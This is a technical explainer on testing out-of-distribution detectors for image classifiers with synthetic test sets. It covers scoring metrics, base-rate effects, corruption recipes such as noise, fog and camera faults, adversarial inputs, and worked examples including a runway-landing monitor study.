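# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors with synthetic out-of-distribution datasets

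## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that warns when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. These warnings matter most where a confident mistake can hurt someone, as in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. Testing a detector requires unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can't collect them all, so they often make their own by distorting known data, generating new data, simulating faults or withholding whole classes from training. A test set containing such inputs is called a synthetic OOD dataset.

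*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) with naming the field. The 2016 paper also started the practice of testing detectors on datasets that other people built for other purposes.

A car might use a classifier to sort camera images into types of traffic sign. If the camera captures a cat, the classifier still returns a sign, perhaps a speed limit and perhaps with high confidence, because it has no output for cats or for "something else". A detector should flag the cat image but not images of ordinary signs.

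In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the model's training data, which here means more photographs of the same types of sign, from similar roads and cameras. OOD data come from a different source or process. The cat is a *novelty*, an input whose true class is not one of the model's classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a less obvious example, a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. A familiar stop sign in thick fog is instead an example of *covariate shift*, in which an input's appearance changes but its class does not.

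Researchers disagree on whether fog or blur makes an image OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region holds nearly all of the first's probability and almost none of the second's. They count a blurry photo of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) use the term more broadly, to include noise and changes in brightness. The broader usage suits synthetic test sets, where distortion is one of the easiest ways to produce unfamiliar data.

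A detector computes a score, s(x), for how unfamiliar an input x is, and flags x as OOD when s(x) exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID ones.

A *monitor* is a detector attached to a working model, whose alarm can cancel the model's output, so that something else has to take over. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that complex systems that rely on cameras often default to handing control to a human driver or braking hard. Handing over control is dangerous when the driver has no time to react, and braking hard is dangerous on a motorway. So a false alarm can also be dangerous.

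### Where the score comes from

The simplest scores use the model's own confidence. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, and treated a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The number is misleading as a probability, because their classifier of handwritten digits gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91% on images of pure random noise. It still works as a ranking, because real digits tended to get even higher values. In about 90% of random pairs of a noise image and a real digit, the noise image got the lower value.

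*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved on this with a method called ODIN. ODIN divides the raw class scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. It also shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which can raise it more for ID images than for OOD ones. For one pair of datasets, ODIN cut the share of OOD images missed from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set so that 95% of ID images passed.

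Other detectors use the network's internal activations, the values that an input produces in a layer before the output. These values form a vector, f(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the training vectors of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and measured how far a new input lies from the nearest cloud. Their measure is the Mahalanobis distance, in squared form:

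d(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Dividing by the covariance makes a difference of a given size add more to the distance in directions where the training data vary little.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a statistical test to check whether activations form such clouds. The test rejected this assumption, so they dropped it. They instead scale all vectors to the same length and score an input by the distance from its vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors.

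Reconstruction methods can work without the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Its developers train it only on ID data, expect it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, and use the error as the score. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this expectation can fail completely. A fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds every point on a flat, unbounded surface fitted to the training data, so a point on that surface has zero error however far it is from every training example. They found similar failures in experiments with non-linear autoencoders, on both tables of numbers and images.

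### From alarms to numbers

Each input in a test ends in one of four outcomes. With OOD as the positive class, they are:

- true positive (TP): an OOD input raises an alarm;
- false negative (FN): an OOD input raises none;
- false positive (FP): an ID input raises an alarm;
- true negative (TN): an ID input raises none.

These definitions depend only on whether the input was unfamiliar. Judging alarms by whether the model's answer was wrong would change which alarms count as correct. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is TP / (TP + FN), and the false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN).

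Both rates rise as the threshold falls. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, AUROC, is the most common measure in the field. It has a simpler reading, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s(OOD) > s(ID)) + ½ P(s(OOD) = s(ID))

Suppose two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three ID inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

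AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone who runs a detector has to choose a threshold. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false alarm rates for detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. Even when the training and test video came from the same dataset, the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames gave a median of 26,406 false alarms in an hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

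Testers therefore usually report AUROC together with the false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95. They lower the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then count the share of ID inputs it also flags. The same detectors mostly score best on both measures. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, the same detector was best on both for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. For the ninth, the detector with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC.

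Two further measures describe a detector at one fixed threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.

### Which class counts as positive

Many papers treat ID as the positive class. In those papers, "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" instead means the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs are accepted as ID. Liang and colleagues used it that way, as did Sun and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (May 2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as their precedent. But Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating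 out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), list Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper among those that treat ID as positive. Both readings have some support, because Hendrycks and Gimpel reported some of their results each way. Some authors never state which convention they use.

The difference can be large. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated the scores of several hypothetical detectors. One wrongly flagged 46% of ID inputs when its threshold was set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, but missed 80% of OOD inputs when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Either figure could appear in a results table as "FPR@95". AUROC avoids this ambiguity because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves it unchanged.

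### Why the share of OOD inputs matters

Precision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which is not a property of the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs, raises a false alarm on 5% of ID inputs, and runs on 10,000 inputs.

| | Half the inputs are OOD | 1% of the inputs are OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| False negatives | 500 | 10 |
| False positives | 250 | 495 |
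| True negatives | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The detector, its two rates and its AUROC are the same in both columns. In the second column, though, more than five in six alarms are false, because there are 99 ID inputs for every OOD one. Plain accuracy doesn't help, because it is about 95% in the second column, and a detector that never raised an alarm would get 99%.

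With precision written in terms of the rates, the cause is easier to see. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% raises precision in the second column to 47.6%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through this case for fraud detection and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since the true one is rarely known precisely.

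Base rates can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector had a precision of 57% and the combination 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. This reversed the practical conclusion suggested by the paper's main results.

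Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than a deployed system would receive, so precision or MCC measured on them will usually be higher than in real use.

### Why testing is hard, and two ways to do it

An ordinary classifier can be tested on more data from the source that supplied its training data, but testing a detector requires samples from everything else, an unbounded set. For the traffic-sign classifier, that set includes cats, fog, a cracked lens, foreign signs and much that nobody has thought of. Liang and colleagues chose not to simply train a network on OOD examples because these "can be infinitely many".

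For any given pair of ID and OOD distributions, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the input is under the OOD distribution divided by how probable it is under the ID one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that no other score achieves a higher detection rate at any false-positive rate. The ideal detector therefore changes with the OOD distribution, and there is no reason to expect one detector to be best on every OOD dataset.

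Sun and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 95% of ID images accepted, the Mahalanobis detector missed 9% of images of house numbers, while the nearest-neighbour detector missed 28%. On photographs of places, they missed 84% and 48% respectively. Testing on only one of these datasets could have made either detector look clearly superior. Zhang and colleagues, who ran nearly 40 methods, also found that no single method was best across datasets.

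One way to get more test data is to collect it, usually from existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues test CIFAR-10 classifiers on handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and photographs of other objects. These images are real, and other laboratories can use the same ones. They still need cleaning. Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from one source and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with the ID data. A more basic limitation is that a borrowed dataset differs from the ID data in subject, colour, framing and resolution all at once, so you can't tell from a good result which difference the detector responded to. Nobody has a ready-made dataset of the most dangerous situations, either. Hodge and colleagues describe data at the edge of a system's intended operating conditions as "expensive if not impossible" to collect.

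The other way is to make the OOD data. A tester can add fog to a photograph of a stop sign and change nothing else, so any change in the score must come from the fog. The tester also controls the severity, knows which inputs are OOD without labelling them, can reproduce conditions too dangerous to photograph, and can make as many datasets as a statistical comparison requires. But such a test covers only the changes its makers thought of, and these may be much easier or harder to detect than the ones the system will encounter in use.

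Random noise, one of the oldest kinds of synthetic OOD data, can be easier or harder to detect than real photographs, depending on the detector. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN and the maximum softmax probability on a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They tuned ODIN's settings separately for each OOD dataset. ODIN missed 0.2% of the noise images and 49.5% of the photographs in one collection of real scenes. The maximum softmax probability missed 95.4% of the noise and 84.8% of the scenes.

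## How are test inputs made by altering or recombining existing data?

Many synthetic OOD datasets contain no new photographs. Their makers take existing images and either distort them or change which classes the model gets to learn. Ferreira and colleagues did both for their 2021 benchmark of monitors, which covers five categories of OOD data:

- novelty: classes that the model never saw in training;
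- noise: slight damage to an image from small sensor failures or interference;
- distributional shift: familiar classes that look different, for instance because the brightness or contrast has changed;
- anomalies: sensor failures so severe that the image loses its meaning, such as a black frame;
- adversarial inputs: small modifications that make the model fail with high confidence.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) use only three categories: novelty, covariate shift and adversarial attack. They build three test sets in each category for every ID dataset.

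*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, and first groups images by their source. *Generated* data are distorted ID images, and include noise, perturbations such as blur and rotation, and adversarial inputs, which the paper calls "wrong predictions". *Collected* data come from another dataset, and can show an unseen object (Japanese characters, for a classifier of handwritten digits), an unseen environment (digits on photographed house fronts) or a "new world" with nothing in common with the training data.

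The three schemes sort six example inputs as follows:

| Test input | Ferreira and colleagues, 2021 | Azeem and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object of an unknown class | novelty | collected: unseen object or new world | novelty |
| Known class in a new setting | distributional shift | collected: unseen environment | covariate shift |
| Known image with added noise | noise | generated: noise | covariate shift |
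| Known image made brighter | distributional shift | generated: perturbation | covariate shift |
| Black frame | anomaly | no class of its own | covariate shift, at a stretch |
| Known image altered by an attacker | adversarial | generated: wrong prediction | adversarial |

The black frame is the hardest case to categorise. In a later survey of safety monitoring, Ferreira and colleagues moved sensor failures into covariate shift, alongside snow and fog. But covariate shift is supposed to leave an image's content intact, and a black frame has no content. A classifier can still recognise a stop sign in fog, but no answer it gives for a black frame can be right. The older category of anomalies keeps these two cases separate.

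The boundary of novelty is also unclear. The 2021 benchmark gives a new type of dog as an example. The survey limits novelty to inputs whose label is outside the model's set, and has a separate category, *semantic shift*, for unusual members of a known class, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer. If a classifier has a single "dog" class, a new breed would therefore be novelty by the benchmark's usage but semantic shift by the survey's.

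Azeem and colleagues' main division is between generated and collected data, and fog can appear in either. Fog drawn onto an ID photograph is generated data, while photographs taken in real fog are collected data from an unseen environment. This division is practical for their tool, which can generate distorted images automatically for any ID dataset but needs a person to choose the collected images. It is less helpful for deciding what a monitor must detect.

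Adversarial inputs may not belong in an OOD test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts the failures they cause as errors on in-distribution data, because people can't see the change and the input looks ordinary.

These choices affect any score averaged over categories, because noise and anomalies make up two of five categories in one scheme and part of one category in another. Azeem and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting each class separately. Their results for a handwritten-digit classifier show large differences between classes that an average could hide. The GradNorm detector had the highest AUROC of any detector on Gaussian noise, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0.00 on digits with inverted colours, so it rated practically every inverted digit as more familiar than the unaltered ones. The Mahalanobis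 detector got 0.66 on the noise and 1.00 on the inverted digits.

### Novelty: pairing datasets or withholding classes

Novelty tests imitate cases like the cat in front of the traffic-sign classifier. A tester can produce such cases by pairing two datasets:

1. Train the classifier and fit the detector on the training images of dataset A.
2. Set aside A's test images as the ID part of the test.
3. Choose a dataset B and remove every class that A also contains.
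4. Resize B's images to the format that the classifier accepts.
5. Label all of B's images OOD and mix them with the ID images.

Ferreira and colleagues made three such pairs for the 2021 benchmark. Two used 43 classes of German traffic signs as ID data, one with Belgian traffic signs as similar OOD data and the other with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as very different OOD data. The third used CIFAR-10 as ID data and the German signs as OOD data. Swapping the datasets gives a new test because both the classifier and the detector learn from different images.

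The third step is easy to get wrong. Azeem and colleagues point out that some German signs show a truck, which is also a CIFAR-10 class. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels such a sign "truck" is arguably correct, so they advise leaving these cases out when reporting a monitor's performance. The German and Belgian signs overlap more obviously, since both countries use the same red octagon for a stop sign. Ferreira and colleagues treat the Belgian signs as new classes and describe no step for removing shared ones. If shared signs stayed in, the evaluation would penalize a detector for reasonably accepting a Belgian stop sign as familiar. Their survey mentions a more careful approach, in which two people independently label the candidate novelty images.

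A tester can make OOD inputs from a single dataset by withholding classes. For CIFAR-10, a tester could remove the truck images from the training data, then train the classifier and fit the detector on the other nine classes. The test images of trucks are then OOD and the rest are ID. Repeating this for every class gives ten OOD datasets, and withholding two classes at a time gives 45. Two of the monitors in the 2021 benchmark were originally tested this way, with one or two classes withheld.

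When one class is held out for testing, all the images still come from the same collection, so a detector that flags an image is more likely to be responding to the new class than it would be if the test images came from another dataset. But each split requires training another classifier, while pairing two datasets can reuse an existing one. The detector is also tested on a nine-class model, although the deployed model would probably have all ten classes.

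### Four pixels under seven alterations

The other recipes change pixel values. Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). For example, four neighbouring pixels in a small image might range from dark grey to white.

| Recipe | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 51 | 102 | 204 | 255 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 4 | 74 | 56 | 215 | 255 |
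| Simple blur | 64 | 115 | 191 | 242 |
| Brightness, severity 4 | 102 | 153 | 255 | 255 |
| Fog, severity 4 | 153 | 153 | 204 | 204 |
| Row shifted by two pixels | 204 | 255 | 51 | 102 |
| Black frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast gradient sign method, 8 levels | 59 | 94 | 196 | 255 |

The severities come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They designed 15 types of corruption and applied each at five severities to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They wanted to know whether classifiers still recognised the objects, so the original labels stayed valid. Researchers later used the same corruptions to create OOD data for testing detectors. The table uses the settings for images up to 32 pixels wide from YAMLE, a software library that contains an adapted copy of the original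 code.

### Noise

To add Gaussian noise, the code first divides pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. It then draws a separate random number z for each value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

x′ = clip(x + c × z, 0, 1)

The constant c sets the strength of the noise. Clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, so the noise can only darken white pixels and lighten black ones. At severity 4, c is 0.09, or about 23 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. If the draws for the four pixels are 1, −2, 0.5 and 1, the values change by about +23, −46, +11 and +23. The last pixel starts at 255, so it would reach 278 and is clipped back to 255.

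Hendrycks and Dietterich chose Gaussian noise because it can appear in low light. They also included shot noise and impulse noise. Shot noise imitates the randomness of light, which arrives in discrete particles. The code replaces each value x with a random count whose average is c × x, then divides the count by c. A smaller c corresponds to less light and produces more noise. Impulse noise imitates errors in stored or transmitted bits by setting a small share of values to the minimum or maximum. In small images, that share rises from 1% at severity 1 to 7% at severity 5.

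### Blur, brightness, fog and snow

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The table uses a simplified version with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the second pixel becomes ¼ × 51 + ½ × 102 + ¼ × 204, or about 115. Hendrycks and Dietterich's defocus blur averages over a disc to imitate an out-of-focus lens, and their motion blur averages along a line to imitate a fast-moving camera. To imitate frosted glass, the code blurs the image slightly and swaps nearby pixels at random.

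The brightness alteration imitates changes in daylight. For a grey pixel, the code adds a constant and clips the result. At severity 4 it adds 0.2, or 51 levels, which turns the third pixel white. The third and fourth pixels are now identical, so darkening the image cannot restore the original.

Fog needs a random cloud pattern F, with values from 0 to 1, which an algorithm for drawing artificial landscapes produces. The code adds the cloud to the image and rescales the result:

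x′ = (x + c × F) × m / (m + c)

where m is the highest value in the original image. With c = 1 and m = 1, each new value is the average of the pixel and the cloud. If the cloud's values at the four pixels are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the first two pixels both become 153 and the last two both become 204. The gap between the darkest and lightest pixel shrinks from 204 levels to 51, much as real fog hides edges. Every image gets its own cloud, so a detector can't simply learn one pattern.

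To add snow, the code fills a layer with random values, enlarges it, and deletes everything below a cutoff so that only separate flakes remain. It then blurs the flakes in one direction to suggest falling, whitens the photograph a little, and adds the layer and a copy rotated by 180 degrees.

The same severity number can mean different amounts of distortion. In YAMLE's copy of the code, severity 5 of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 for images up to 32 pixels wide and 0.38 for images wider than 64. The effect also varies by type of distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that their fog often hides an object more than their brightness change does, which is why they divided each classifier's errors by those of a fixed older network before averaging. Dang and colleagues used a single strength for each of their three covariate shifts: brightness multiplied by 3, blur with a radius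 of 2, and pixelation at a ratio of 0.5. Testing at a single strength can't show whether a detector fails gradually or all at once. None of these settings is enough by itself to determine when a distorted image has become OOD.

Testers also have to choose which images to distort. The CIFAR-10 version of the corruptions, in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), uses only the 10,000 test images, with a full set at each severity. For the 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues applied 19 transformations to CIFAR-10 and to the German signs, at low and high intensity. They made the OOD images by transforming each dataset in full, including the classifier's training images, and used an unaltered 20% that the classifier had not seen as the ID images. A detector that partly measures whether the network has seen an image before could do worse on such a test than on one that distorts only test images.

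Saving an altered image can change it further. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their altered ImageNet images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they note that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. If the ID images didn't go through the same compression, a detector might respond to the JPEG damage instead of the noise. Saving the clean images in the same way would remove this risk.

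### Broken cameras

The simplest alteration sets every pixel value to 0, which produces a black frame. A tester can also shift pixels by moving each row of the image sideways by a different amount and wrapping the pixels that fall off one end around to the other. For example, shifting a row by two pixels turns 51, 102, 204, 255 into 204, 255, 51, 102. Shifting keeps all the original values, so a detector that uses only average brightness could not distinguish the shifted image from the original.

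In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) worked out how five parts of a car's camera (the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor) can fail and what the output would then look like. A broken shutter, diaphragm or iris can make an image anything from entirely black to entirely white. A faulty sensor can produce dead pixels or bands of parallel lines. The laser of a lidar, a device that measures distance with light, can also damage the sensor and leave bright lines across the picture. If the processor skips noise reduction or colour reconstruction, the image is damaged even though the lens and sensor work. Water in the camera body can stop the camera from producing an image.

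They also wrote software to reproduce the failures and ran it in 130 configurations on photographs from a driving dataset, so the alteration in each test image has a physical cause. But they had no data to rate the risk of each failure, so a test built this way can include many faults without showing how often a driver would encounter them.

Their analysis also makes the boundary between distributional shift and anomaly less clear. A slightly stuck diaphragm darkens the image a little, and a fully stuck one makes it black. The 2021 scheme puts these images in different categories, although they differ only in brightness. Classifying images by cause doesn't solve this, because the same darker image could come from a faulty diaphragm or from dusk.

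### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input imitates a deliberate attack. In the physical world, an attacker might paint black lines on a road so that a car reads them as lane markings. The usual test recipe is digital and assumes that the attacker knows the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

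x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, θ is the model's parameters, and y is the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result has to stay within the valid range, which again requires clipping. If the signs for the four pixels are +, −, − and +, and ε is 8 levels, the values become 59, 94, 196 and 255.

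These changes are smaller than most of those in the noise example, but their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, FGSM changes the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the sum changes by about 0.96. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes typically change the sum by ε × m × √n, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less.

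Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled images. The classifier got 87% of the altered images wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. A detector that relies on low confidence would probably miss most of these images, so the attack tests for a weakness that ordinary noise may not reveal.

An FGSM test set is also specific to one network, because it is made using that network's gradient. In another of their experiments, on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of images made with its own gradient but only 40.9% of those made with the gradient of a larger network that had trained on adversarial images. If two laboratories share an FGSM set but use different classifiers, the attack may be much weaker for one of them, whereas a shared set of foggy photographs gives both the same test. Dang and colleagues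 used two other attacks besides FGSM: PGD, which takes repeated small steps of a similar kind, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

### An example from 2026: landing an aircraft

Dario and colleagues used Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to test monitors for a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They started from 2,212 computer-generated test images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. They left out the real footage in the same dataset because the program had trained only on generated images. They then applied brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and Gaussian noise at three severities each, producing 15 altered copies of the test set, or 33,180 images.

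The corruptions changed the images but not the records of the aircraft's position and attitude, so a monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was on a normal approach couldn't detect them. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data.

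On unaltered images, the runway program made an error in 20.2% of cases, and the monitor rejected 19.1% of images. The figures for altered images, from mild to strong, were:

| Corruption | Images with a program error (%) | Images rejected by the monitor (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 28.1, 45.1, 60.5 | 81.0, 98.3, 100 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 42.1, 61.6 | 34.0, 100, 100 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2, 38.6, 40.7 | 19.6, 19.4, 71.7 |
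| Fog | 24.2, 26.1, 29.3 | 40.0, 78.6, 94.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9, 60.0, 81.6 | 99.8, 100, 100 |

Testing at three severities revealed a failure that testing only at a strong setting would have missed. At the first two levels of frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected about as many images as it did with no corruption, although the program's error rate had almost doubled by the second level. The monitor probably missed the blur because swapping nearby pixels barely changes an image's overall brightness or saturation. With the strongest fog, by contrast, the monitor rejected 95% of the images, but the program still handled about 71% of them correctly.

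Fog also fits poorly with the study's own definition of OOD data. Dario and colleagues define OOD data as unfamiliar inputs from within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Their landing system is meant for clear daylight without fog or rain, so a foggy image lies outside that domain, and the monitor that checks operating conditions should catch it. The dataset had no weather records for that monitor to check, so they used fog to test the OOD monitor instead.

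## How are wholly new test images generated, searched for or simulated?

A tester can also make OOD images from scratch instead of distorting ID photographs. Plain colours and random patterns take a few lines of code. Realistic images need a trained generator or a simulator, and the tester can then search its possible outputs for images that cause failures.

### Plain colours, stripes and noise

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, published 17 sets of simple artificial images alongside NINCO, a dataset of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They checked every photograph by hand to make sure it showed none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call the artificial sets "OOD unit-tests", after the programming term for a small check on one piece of a program.

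Each set has 400 images. Four sets contain images of a single flat colour: black, white, a random shade of grey, or a random colour ("monochrome"). Other sets contain coloured stripes, kinds of noise, or ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. The images have the same sizes and file formats as randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, so differences in size or format can't help a detector pass.

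Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images pass as ID. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than a set share of the artificial images, and they suggest 10%. They report the number of failed tests separately from the average miss rate on NINCO, because any good detector should catch these images and a serious failure may barely change the average. For example, the ViM detector on a ConvNeXt network missed 41.5% of NINCO images, averaged over the 64 classes, and every black image. Counting black images as a 65th class would raise its average only to 42.4%.

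ViM measures how far an input's activations lie from the directions in which the training activations vary most, and combines this with the class scores. The cosine detector in the table below compares the direction of an input's activation vector with that of each class's average vector. Both networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The figures show the percentage of artificial images that the detectors accepted as ID.

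| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome | Horizontal stripes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

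On ConvNeXt, ViM rejected nearly all the monochrome images, which are each filled with one random colour, but accepted every black, white and grey image. A random colour is almost never exactly grey, so the monochrome test barely covers colourless images. A tester who used only that test would have concluded that ViM handles blank frames well and missed its failure on black ones, which a broken or covered camera can easily produce.

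ViM and the Mahalanobis detector each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Yet the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer passed all 17 tests and had the lowest average miss rate on NINCO of any detector-network combination, 27.5%. A detector's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

Unit tests are very easy to make, and their images are clearly not ID data, but they cover so little that passing them is only a minimum requirement. Some researchers still use a single set of noise images as their extreme case. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 5,000 images of Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey. The noise is so strong that clipping sets about a third of all pixel values to the minimum or maximum, so a detector could identify these images just by counting extreme values.

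### Searching for a detector's worst mistakes

A finite test set leaves gaps even within one kind of OOD input. No collection of cat photographs contains every combination of fur colour, eye colour and pose. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search these gaps with a method called Evaluation-via-Generation. A generator g turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image g(z). They choose the generator so that all its images should be OOD, then look for the image with the lowest unfamiliarity score:

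z* = argmin over z of s(g(z))

Yoon and colleagues used three generators, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The first uses five numbers to rotate, move, enlarge and slant an existing OOD image. The second uses four numbers to change an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third produces new images from 64 numbers and is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. They trained one GAN on photographs of house numbers and another on celebrity faces, so that the generated images would resemble those two OOD datasets.

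A search that only ever moves to lower scores can get stuck, because a small change to z may make the score worse even when a much better image exists elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a random walk that favours low scores but sometimes accepts a higher one. In the long run, it visits each z with a probability proportional to

exp(−s(g(z)) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the walk favours low scores. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID data, and set T to 1. Each walk, or chain, works as follows:

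1. Choose a random starting point z.
2. Add a small random change to get a new point z′.
3. Generate the image g(z′) and run the detector on it.
4. Move to z′ if its score is lower. If its score is higher by an amount Δ, move with probability exp(−Δ / T), and otherwise stay at z.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chain has taken 2,000 steps, then keep the lowest-scoring image it visited.

With T = 1, a chain accepts 37% of steps that raise the score by one standard deviation and 5% of steps that raise it by three.

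Each test combined one detector, one generator and one OOD dataset, and used 5,000 chains, so the detector had to score 10 million images. The fastest detectors took 1.8 seconds per 10,000 images and the slowest took 267. At those speeds, scoring alone takes between half an hour and three days per test. Training the two GANs took another 24 hours on two graphics processors.

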